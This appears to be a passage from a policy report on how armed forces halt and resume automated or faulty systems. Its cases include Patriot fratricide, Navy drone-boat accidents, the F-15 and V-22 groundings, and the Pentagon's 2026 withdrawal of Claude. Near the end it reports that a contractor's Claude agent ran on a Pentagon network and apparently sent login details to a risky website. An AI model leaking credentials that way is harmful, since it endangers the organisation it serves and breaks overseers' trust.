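Commanders wanted another check before any further launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher would not fire until someone returned it to ready.

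On 2 April (the date given in The Register, 2004), radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

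The standby order had removed the ability to fire but left the decision to fire with the computer, so the missile launched as soon as the officer restored that ability. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, and his argument is stronger than the board's. Under the new arrangement, an order that sounded like "get ready" meant "fire", and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

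In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriots, barred crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No battery fired again during the invasion.

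### Why the batteries stayed

Patriot had been doing its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition commanders also feared chemical warheads, which could have made any missile that got through more harmful.

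The Air Force's order was still a gamble. All nine interceptions came in roughly the first two weeks. At that pace, Patriot would have faced about ten more missiles in the rest of the 30-day campaign and, without new restrictions, would have shot down perhaps two more friendly aircraft. The order made sense if the Air Force expected few further missiles or thought it could give permission in time. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, which Hawley attributes to luck. Because the batteries stayed in place rather than being sent home, the Air Force could at least have restored their authority quickly if the threat had grown.

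The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air-defence systems did not share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, and the Iraq campaign was nothing like one.

The third shortfall partly reflects how few missiles Iraq fired. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. But because it faced only nine real missiles, those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The software could therefore have been a bad choice over Kuwait even if it was reasonable for the war its designers had in mind.

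To fix this, the board wanted to give operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system more, but he doubts that people can supervise it reliably. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. An operator who has watched the computer be right for weeks will find it hard to overrule it in that minute.

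*Machine Failing* (2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, also looks for causes beyond the operators. Its theory is that military accidents stem from how forces buy and develop software, and the Patriot shootdowns are one of its four cases.

The Army added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to check the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. As of 2017, Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to fire, under a restriction imposed in the middle of a campaign about 14 years earlier.

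The Army could have acted on Hawley's 1992 warning by training crews better, at modest cost. But Hawley concedes that specialists in his field, though good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, are very weak at predicting how many or when. Such a warning gives a commander a reason to be careful with automatic mode, but no estimate of p to weigh against the loss of a missile defence.

### The Navy's autonomous boats

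By 2025 the US Navy was buying dozens of uncrewed speedboats a month. The 16-foot boat, called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), is made by BlackSea Technologies. The Navy and its partners were still developing the software that would let it steer itself.

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing GARC drone boats out of a Californian harbour with the autonomy software switched off. One GARC suddenly accelerated, capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. A passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains why. An operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the GARC out of autonomous mode. The software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, then required the GARC to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible under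 tow. The captain had no way to take control. The GARC then turned back towards him, and another captain had to put his own boat between them.

The test team held an immediate safety stand-down and began adding safety procedures, a Navy spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say how long the stand-down lasted, but it was testing boats again within weeks. In July, a Corsair boat made by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials were working on the software fault, a GARC, a rival boat, hit the Corsair's side and vaulted over its deck.

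*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error. Some of the failures were in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million.

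It is not clear how much that pause achieved. L3Harris's software was running on the boat in the June accident, but there is no public evidence that it was on either boat in July. Before the accidents, Munoz (2025) reported in *Navy League 2025* that the company's development work with the Defense Innovation Unit was contracted only until August. If this was the same contract, the pause came just before it was due to end. There appears to be no public account of how the pause ended.

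The technical fixes are better documented. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. These were sensible responses to the June accident, but they would not stop a boat from stalling or make another boat steer around it.

The program still recovered quickly. By March 2026 GARCs had spent more than 450 hours on patrol in the US campaign against Iran, a Pentagon spokesman told Reuters in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, though another GARC had recently broken down in a test. Even if the patrolling boats had no dangerous failures, 450 hours would show only that such failures probably happen less than once every 150 hours. On 12 July three Corsairs struck an Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship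 Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). Five days later a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise (Barrett, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, 2026). In September Saronic won a production contract for a 180-foot vessel after an evaluation at sea that covered more than 140 scenarios (Schuler, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*, 2026).

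None of this shows that the Navy has verified the autonomy software. People can drive a GARC by remote control, and a one-way attack on a fixed target like a port requires much less judgement than operating as the kind of self-directed swarm the Pentagon wants.

### The Army's battlefield network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, NGC2, puts sensors, weapons and planning software on one network. A team led by the defence technology company Anduril won the contract for a prototype in July 2025. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo that its basic security had "critical deficiencies", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

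According to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025), Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or "verify that the software itself is secure". Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting access unnoticed.

This resembles the complaint about the Chinook's engine software, because in both cases officials could not establish what they needed to know. But Chiulli was worried about intruders and about users seeing things they should not. The memo's main findings do not concern software that makes bad decisions, so it is weak precedent for halting an AI system over its judgement.

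The memo does not seem to have halted anything. The Army was preparing another field test when the memo leaked in October, and both the Army and Anduril said they had already dealt with the problems. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company had turned on features its software already had but the first prototype lacked. Luckey had an obvious interest in playing the memo down, but his explanation is plausible because access controls and activity logs are familiar technology that engineers can add in weeks.

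Some later evidence suggests that the Army can now see more of what happens on the network. Officials told reporters that every application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it joins, and that scanning continues afterwards. During a test in summer 2026, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). NGC2 has more than 40 applications, so the Army could isolate one and carry on with the rest.

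The prototype phase ended in July 2026, when the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand. In September a corps in Texas became the first unit to replace an older network with it. In October Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps, the Army's headquarters for the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The corps's commander hopes to have the system throughout the formation by late 2027, but *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that he named funding as the obstacle.

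### Authority and operational use

Only Patriot was in operational use when it failed, and it alone lost its authority to act. A prototype is easier to halt because nobody depends on it, but there is also less reason to halt it, because it puts fewer people at risk and engineers find its faults through testing. A long halt to the boat trials would have deprived engineers of evidence, much as grounding the F-22 eventually did.

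Three cases are too few to establish that operational use caused the difference. Patriot was also the only one of the three systems that had killed anyone, and the Air Force acted decisively only after the second shootdown. If the towboat captain had drowned in June 2025, the Navy might well have stopped its trials for months.

No force got rid of its system, whereas the Defense Department set out to get rid of Claude in 2026. Each could limit one part and keep the rest. A Patriot radar is still useful when its launchers need permission to fire, a drone boat can run under remote control, and a network can run without one application. The Chinook HC.3, by contrast, was little use without its suspect displays. A commander who doubts an automated system's judgement can restrict it without losing much only if the system is still useful when someone else makes the decisions.

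## How use resumes, and when it does not

A restriction leaves a system in use, but a full halt needs some way to end. The path back to service has roughly seven steps:

1. Contain the hazard by stopping every aircraft that might have it.
2. Inspect the fleet for the same fault.
3. Find the cause or, failing that, bound the risk, which means working out which aircraft could be affected and how likely an accident is.
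4. Restrict use so that any remaining hazard can do less harm.
5. Retrain crews whose skills have lapsed.
6. Resume in stages, usually starting with the soundest aircraft or the most experienced crews.
7. Lift the limits once a lasting fix is in place.

Few forces complete all seven steps. They most often leave the search for the root cause unfinished, which can go wrong, as it did with the US Air Force's F-15 fighters.

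### The F-15, cleared twice

On 2 November 2007 an F-15C broke in half during a training flight over Missouri. The pilot ejected and survived. The next day the Air Force grounded its entire fleet of nearly 700 F-15s.

General John Corley, head of Air Combat Command, let the newest version, the F-15E, return to flight first. Its structure differed from that of the older A to D models, and engineers judged that it did not share their weakness. Wicke's *Officials begin to clear F-15Es to full-mission status* reports that each F-15E needed a 13-hour inspection to confirm this. On 21 November Corley released the older models too, if each passed an inspection. The U.S. Air Force's *Entire F-15 fleet returning to flight* reports that the cause was still under investigation and that Corley openly accepted "a degree of risk" because the country needed the aircraft.

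That return lasted a week. Metallurgists examining the wreckage found that a longeron, one of the long metal beams that hold the cockpit section to the rest of the aircraft, had cracked and failed. Air Combat Command's *F-15 A-D models ordered to stand down for additional inspections* (2007) explains that earlier inspections had covered this area only in general, and that engineers now wanted a technique aimed at the longerons. On 3 December, after inspectors had found more cracks, Corley stopped the older models until further notice. Aircraft that passed an inspection would no longer return to flight immediately, a change that Air Combat Command (2007) announced two days later.

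By 21 November the Air Force had cleared 294 of the older models to fly. Inspectors eventually found cracks in nine of about 440 aircraft, or 2 per cent. If the cracked aircraft were spread evenly through the fleet and the first inspection caught none of them, about six were among the 294 cleared.

The second return to flight was much better founded. *Air Force leaders discuss F-15 accident, future* (Buzanowski) reports that the longeron on the crashed aircraft had not met its design specification and had cracked in a turn at seven times the force of gravity, so engineers could measure the same part on every other aircraft. On 8 January 2008 Corley cleared the roughly 60 per cent whose longerons had no cracks and matched the blueprints (Air Combat Command, 2008). The others waited while engineers worked out whether their longerons were strong enough despite the deviations. *ACC issues latest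 release from stand down for F-15s* (Air Combat Command, 2008) reports that he released 149 of these in mid-February, subject to inspections tailored to each aircraft. The nine cracked aircraft stayed on the ground.

Corley's first decision was reasonable, though it turned out badly. He could not have known that the metallurgists were days from an answer. But the F-15Es were already flying again and other fighters were covering the older models' duties, so waiting another week would have done little harm.

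Clearing aircraft one at a time works when a fault varies between aircraft and inspectors can detect it. A thin longeron in one F-15 is weak evidence about the next, but an inspector can measure both. The method does not help with a fault that every copy shares, such as a software error, and it did not help with the V-22's gears because inspectors could not see the flaws.

### Which steps can be skipped

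A force that does not know the root cause needs another measure to make flying acceptable. The V-22 had the 30-minute rule, and F-22 pilots were ordered to end the flight at the first symptom. Both measures depended on the crew getting some warning. Corley had no equivalent for the F-15, because a pilot would get no warning before the aircraft broke in half.

Aircraft can also return to service without restrictions. The Air Force put no flight restrictions on the F-15s it cleared in January 2008. It stopped flying its B-2 stealth bombers in December 2022 after one made an emergency landing, its landing gear collapsed and its wing caught fire. When flights resumed on 22 May 2023, Major General Andrew Gebara, who commanded the bomber force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews would fly full operational missions. The most experienced pilots would go first, and the rest would need several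 weeks to catch up.

Gebara also said that the Air Force had found the cause and dealt with it, but he would not say what the cause was. Outsiders had no way to check until August 2025, when Air Force Times (2025) reported the accident board's findings that a coupling in the hydraulic system had failed and that a design flaw had let the landing gear unlock during an emergency extension. The board's inquiry ran until June 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, so the bombers flew for 13 months before it finished. Gebara's statement could still be true, because a separate safety investigation started earlier and engineers can identify a broken coupling long before a board completes its report.

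How much retraining crews need depends mostly on how long they have been out of the air. In January 2024, a month into the V-22 grounding, Colonel Matthew Danner of the 31st Marine Expeditionary Unit said his crews could be back at full readiness within a couple of days. By March, the Marine Corps expected some squadrons to need until late spring or early summer, according to its *Marine Corps Returns MV-22 to Flight Status* (2024). A halt therefore becomes more disruptive as it goes on, and some of the disruption continues after it ends.

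The US Army moved much faster with its AH-64 Apache attack helicopters. It grounded the whole fleet on 14 August 2026, two days after a crash at Fort Hood in Texas killed both pilots (ABC News' *Army temporarily grounds all Apache helicopter flights after fatal crash* (2026)). Flights resumed just over a week later, although the Army had not disclosed the cause of the crash. Foreign operators therefore could not tell whether their own Apaches had the same problem (Shephard's *US Army resumes Apache flights as cause of fatal Texas crash remains*).

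On 2 October the Army grounded about 400 of its roughly 700 Apaches again, this time because of a new type of transmission. An internal investigation had already found that the transmission could fail in a way that cut off tail rotor thrust, electrical power and hydraulics. *Army grounds fleet of AH-64Es for second time in three months* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that Apaches had at least four Class A mishaps in a year, against three for all the Army's other helicopters combined. One of the four involved a "catastrophic transmission failure". The second grounding does not necessarily show that the Army resumed flights too soon in August. It came from accumulated inspections and engineering analysis, and Defense One's *Army’s Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week* (2026) reported that the known transmission fault was not considered a factor in the Fort Hood crash.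 Officials expected the second grounding to last for months, according to Army Times's *Latest AH-64 Apache grounding likely to last months, officials say* (2026).

### The halts compared

The table lists these cases, those from earlier sections and three more: India's Dhruv helicopter, Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle and Australia's MRH-90 helicopter. "First warning" means the first known sign of the hazard that led to the halt. A dash means the column does not apply or there is no clear public answer.

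| System | Trigger | First warning to halt | Length | Cause known at return? | Conditions of return | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM-A, 1990 | Laboratory directors' testimony | Over 15 years | Permanent on peacetime alert | Never returned to alert | – | – |
| Chinook HC.2, 1994 | Engine malfunctions, unverified software | Months | Six weeks, test pilots only | No | Weight limit | Test pilots stopped again six weeks later |
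| Chinook HC.3, 2001 | Software nobody could verify | Halted on arrival | About eight years | No fault shown | New cockpit | – |
| F-15A–D, first halt, 2007 | Break-up in flight | One day | 18 days | No | General inspection | Cracks found within a week |
| F-15A–D, second halt, 2007–08 | Cracked longerons | About a day | Six to 11 weeks | Yes | Targeted and repeated inspections | – |
| F-22, 2011 | Unexplained pilot symptoms | Three years | 20 weeks | No | Daily inspections, oxygen sensor, filter | 11 unexplained incidents in six months |
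| Ajax, 2020–22 | Noise and vibration harming crews | About two years | About two years, with a break | Partly | Design changes, hearing protection | About 30 soldiers ill in 2025 |
| B-2, 2022–23 | Landing gear collapse and fire | Days | Five months | Yes, according to officials | Undisclosed | – |
| MRH-90, 2023 | Fatal crash | About a day | Permanent | Never returned | – | – |
| V-22, 2023–24 | Fatal crash, signs of a failed part | 12 years | Three months | Failed part only | Part checks, 30-minute rule | Gear failure eight months later |
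| Dhruv, army and air force, 2025 | Fatal crash | Days | Almost four months | Failed part only | Extra checks | – |
| Dhruv, navy and coast guard, 2025 | Same crash | Days | At least a year | Failed part only | New parts with a short permitted life (expected) | – |
| Apache, August 2026 | Fatal crash | Two days | Just over a week | Not disclosed | – | – |
| Apache, October 2026 | Transmission inspections and analysis | At least five months | Months (expected) | – | Inspection and repair | – |

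Forces usually halted use within days of a fatal crash or a collapsed landing gear. When they had only warnings, they took months or years, and in the SRAM-A's case more than 15 years. They halted the V-22 12 years after the first warning, but only a week after the Yakushima crash.

Only the second F-15 return clearly followed a public explanation of the accident. The recurrence column is the weakest in the table, because each return was followed by a different amount of flying and new reporting orders inflated the F-22's count. It therefore gives only weak support to the idea that problems recur when the cause is unknown, though the first F-15 return, the F-22 and the V-22 all fit that pattern.

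### The Dhruv and the crisis with Pakistan

India's armed forces rely on the Dhruv helicopter for transport, rescue and supply in the mountains. Counts of the fleet range from about 250 to more than 330. On 5 January 2025, a coast guard Dhruv stopped responding to its pilots and crashed at Porbandar, killing three people. Investigators found a fracture in the swashplate, which passes the pilot's commands to the rotor blades. Pilots cannot recover a helicopter after that part fails, so the manufacturer, Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), recommended grounding every Dhruv.

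On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Within days some Dhruvs were flying in the region again, cleared only for specific emergencies. On 1 May HAL cleared the army's and air force's Dhruvs for normal operations. ThePrint's *Amid escalating tensions with Pakistan, grounded ALH fleet for Army, IAF cleared* (2025) cites defence sources who said no part needed immediate replacement across the fleet, though operators had to make extra checks.

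The dates suggest that the crisis sped up the return to flight. *India grapples with prolonged grounding of Advanced Light Helicopters* (Kadidal and Tripathi, 2025) cites a source at HAL who said in late April that the fleet might stay grounded for another two months. But the army and air force were flying the helicopters again within days.

However, the two months seem to have been an estimate for the whole fleet, which is a more ordinary explanation. *India clears Dhruv helicopters in army, air force for flight operations* (Kadidal, 2025) reports that HAL was still giving the same figure on 5 May, after the clearance, because the 38 navy and coast guard helicopters needed more investigation. The investigators' final report was due in May anyway (Defense News, 2025). Inspectors had also found cracked swashplates in the naval version, which was a technical reason to separate the fleets.

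The Dhruvs almost certainly got their emergency clearance in April because of the crisis. The crisis probably brought the general clearance forward by weeks at most. It had no effect on the naval fleet, which stayed grounded for at least a year.

That second halt continued because nobody could explain the cracks. The part should last tens of thousands of hours, but some had failed after a few hundred. HAL suggested that the way the navy and coast guard used their helicopters might be the cause, so in July and August 2025 test crews flew an instrumented Dhruv from shore and from ships in heavy seas. Kumar (2026), an independent aviation writer, reports in *Indian Navy ALH Dhruv Fleet Set To Resume Flying* that they found no significant unexpected loads. He suspects a bad batch of parts made around 2018–19. This fits the evidence better than HAL's explanation, because older naval Dhruvs had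 flown from ships for two decades without such failures. He expected the naval fleet to return in stages, with new swashplates that crews would have to replace early. NAVAIR had likewise set an 800-hour limit on the V-22's clutch part.

An earlier fix had not prevented the 2025 crash. In 2023 the Dhruv fleet stood down for a month after a naval helicopter ditched off Mumbai (Avionews' *India* reported its return). HAL then replaced aluminium control rods with steel ones in some helicopters and had crews check them every 100 flying hours instead of every 300, according to DefenseMirror's *India Clears Army, Air Force ALH Dhruv Helicopters for Operations After Safety*. The 2025 crash involved a different part of the same control system.

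### Does urgent need shorten a halt?

Commanders who badly need a grounded aircraft tend to get exceptions before the grounding ends. The B-2s could fly throughout their stand-down if the president ordered it, as Whiteman Air Force Base announced at the start. During the V-22 grounding, a Marine unit in the Red Sea and the eastern Mediterranean could fly its Ospreys in an emergency with a three-star officer's approval. USNI News (2023) reported that the unit was there mainly in case Americans had to leave Lebanon. Marines in Africa flew V-22s on operational missions from mid-January 2024, about seven weeks before the grounding ended.

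These exceptions are consistent with the reasons for the halt. The earlier invented example had a risk of one crash in 48,000 hours. At that rate, a four-hour evacuation flight would have a one in 12,000 chance of crashing, which most commanders would accept to get people out of a war zone. The evacuation is as dangerous per hour as a training flight, but it is worth far more.

Need can also change the order of inspections. Inspectors finished with the F-15Es in and around the Middle East while those elsewhere were still waiting. Maintainers at Bagram in Afghanistan, who wanted more flying time, then got permission to lengthen the interval between major inspections from 200 flying hours to 400 ahead of the Air Force's schedule (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In October 2026 the Army was ordering its Apache inspections by mission need, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Progressing Through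 AH-64E Inspections Amid Grounding*.

War or crisis does not always shorten a halt. India's naval Dhruvs stayed grounded through the confrontation with Pakistan, and Britain's HC.3 Chinooks stayed out of service through years of war in Afghanistan. The Air Force's order on Patriot is the hardest case to explain, because it came in the middle of a war, when missile defence was needed immediately. But many friendly aircraft were also flying, so the war had raised the risk from an error as well as the risk of going without Patriot.

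### Substitutes

During the V-22 grounding, the Navy relied on an aircraft it was about to retire, the C-2 Greyhound, which dates from the 1960s. V-22s had been taking over the C-2's job of carrying people, mail and spare parts to aircraft carriers. The Navy had 15 C-2s left in one squadron. It paused their retirement and sent them to carriers in the Pacific and the Middle East, as Scott (2024) reported. Some of the pilots had already moved to other jobs, so the Navy had to reassemble crews quickly.

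Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, who commanded the Navy's air forces, told a conference in February 2024 that the C-2s had kept the operational effects "limited" but that the effects would become significant if the V-22s did not return (Breaking Defense, 2024). The Navy was lucky that the V-22s failed when they did, because a few years later it would have had no C-2s to call back.

The Marines had fewer alternatives. Danner's unit lost the use of 11 Ospreys two days into an exercise to capture an airfield on a Japanese island, and carried out the task with four CH-53E heavy helicopters and seven light attack helicopters. Danner told Military Times (2024) that he could still move the same number of people and things, but would struggle to do it for five days in a row. The loss was an inconvenience in a short exercise but would have been serious in a long campaign, so C in the inequality grows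 more than proportionally with the length of the grounding.

The aircraft that replace a grounded type can also crash. The CH-53E's rate of Class A mishaps over 2015–24 was about twice the Marine V-22's. At those rates, moving 10,000 flight hours from V-22s to CH-53Es would cause an expected 0.3 or so more serious accidents. But a CH-53E carries heavier loads, so it may need fewer hours to do the same work, and after the Yakushima crash nobody could be sure that the V-22's past rate still applied. In February 2024 a CH-53E crashed and killed five Marines. Aviation experts told Task & Purpose that the V-22 grounding had almost certainly increased use of the CH-53E (*Are Marines relying more on the CH-53E helicopters while their Ospreys are*), though there is no evidence that the extra work contributed to this crash.

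A temporary grounding can become permanent when replacements are already on order. On 28 July 2023, an Australian Army MRH-90 transport helicopter crashed off Queensland during a night exercise, killing all four crew. Australia grounded the fleet, which it had already decided to retire by the end of 2024 and replace with American Black Hawks. In September 2023, with the investigation unfinished, Defence Minister Richard Marles announced that the MRH-90 would not fly again. Even a successful investigation would have allowed only about another year of use, part of it taken up by retraining. Without the Black Hawks, Australia would have had a strong reason to work through the seven steps.

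Britain had no such alternative to Ajax, an armoured reconnaissance vehicle whose noise and vibration injured soldiers during trials. The Army restricted its use in 2018 and halted trials in late 2020, but the government persisted with the contract, worth about £5.5 billion. In November 2025 ministers declared the first vehicles ready for operations. Later that month about 30 soldiers fell ill after an exercise in the vehicles, and the Army stopped using Ajax for training while it investigated. Ajax had by then passed years of further trials, but these had evidently not settled whether crews could use it safely for long periods.

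### The halts nobody recorded

The cases in the table are mostly American or British, and most became well known because someone died or the halt lasted a long time. A three-day stand-down of one squadron that finds nothing is unlikely to make the news, so the table probably makes halts look longer and more dramatic than they usually are.

Halts that officials considered but rejected are even harder to find. The 1974 warning about the SRAM-A is public because a weapons laboratory later reproduced an engineer's letter in a technical report. The V-22 program's early risk estimates became public after a crash, through documents a journalist obtained. This report includes the Air Force's choice to keep flying F-16s in the 1980s only because a general mentioned it while discussing a different aircraft.

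Counting only the publicly known cases could greatly overstate how often commanders halt a suspect system. Suppose engineers raise 50 serious doubts about systems that have not yet had an accident, and commanders order a halt for five of them. If all five halts become public but only two of the 45 refusals do, an outsider will know of seven cases and calculate a halt rate of 71 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

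The known refusals to ground a system are also a skewed sample, because many came to light after a disaster. The Chinook HC.2 and V-22 cases make it look reckless to keep flying, while cases where commanders overruled doubts and nothing went wrong leave little record. The table can therefore show that forces sometimes halt a system before they understand the fault and often resume using it while they still don't understand it, but not how likely any particular doubt is to lead to a halt.

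## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Claude, an AI model that its forces had relied on during a war. This is the only publicly known case of a military withdrawing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). The department withdrew Claude because of a dispute over terms of use, not a safety finding. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic, Claude's developer, insisted on two exceptions.

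### What Claude did in Maven

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, Anthropic supplied the Defense Department with special versions, called Claude Gov, through other contractors. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a Northern District of California judgment in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

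Claude's best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to turn large amounts of classified data into intelligence and lists of targets. Soon after the ban, McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven was identifying and ranking targets in real time for the US campaign in Iran. Claude sorted and summarised information for Maven's users but, as Scientific American pointed out, could not fire a weapon. GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) reports that language models allowed the military to process five times as many targets a day. If so, switching Claude off without a substitute would have cut the daily number by four-fifths.

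Removing Claude was slow because technicians had to disconnect it from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified data. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Operators had also learned where Claude tended to make mistakes, and a new model's mistakes would be different. In mid-February, an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

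### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for general AI tools. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Until then, the department had worked under both bans without treating them as a security risk.

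The reasons given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were partly technical. He told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things existing law never anticipated.

The ban on autonomous warfare therefore resembles an operating limit set by an aircraft manufacturer. In most of the aircraft cases, the military had doubts about a machine and restricted it or stopped using it. Here the manufacturer doubted that its product was fit for one purpose, and the military dropped the product rather than accept the limit.

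Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since together they imply that the department considered Claude both too dangerous to keep and too important to lose. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

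### From the order to the last system

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though the government later admitted it had no legal basis for that order.

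Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then sent a memo telling its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, reportedly with exemptions for critical missions. The Northern District of California dates the memo to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later appeal ruling, gives 6 March. Either date puts the deadline at the start of September.

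The orders set no condition for resuming use, and Hegseth called his decision final, which makes this a withdrawal rather than a grounding. But on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Michael evidently still thought use could resume if the two sides agreed on a contract clause.

The department went on using Claude in the meantime. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, cites CBS News as reporting that Claude was used in operations against Iran, and McNamee reports that the military intended to keep using it until a replacement was ready. The Marine Corps moved faster. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In early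 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the missed August target to Claude's presence in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but the delay was five weeks at most if use had ended by 5 October.

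This late finish and Michael's remark about Maven could both be true, despite seeming to conflict. Maven was only one of the systems involved, and by Michael's own figure about a tenth of the classified work had yet to move on 10 September. His claim about Maven is harder to check. If the department was still testing replacements in June, Maven probably switched in June or July, four or five months after the order. Michael had helped to make the policy he was defending, so he had a reason to present the move as quick. He may also have meant that other models had become Maven's default while some users still had Claude.

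The department may not have known all the places where Claude was running. At the end of October, Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, relayed a WIRED report that a contractor's Claude agent had run on a Pentagon network for two months. The agent appeared to have sent Pentagon login details to a risky website. Nobody can count copies of a model the way an Air Force commander can count aircraft on a runway when contractors reach the model through their own accounts.

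### Two laws and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the second law must be filed there.

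| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
| Appeal | Government's appeal against the March ruling, paused to await the Washington court | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, pending on 20 November |

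Neither court required the department to take Claude back, so the migration continued regardless of which side was winning. The California injunction explicitly allowed the department to switch suppliers by lawful means, and the second designation remained in force. According to MeriTalk, this meant that in April Anthropic could not have Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies.

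### The evidence in California

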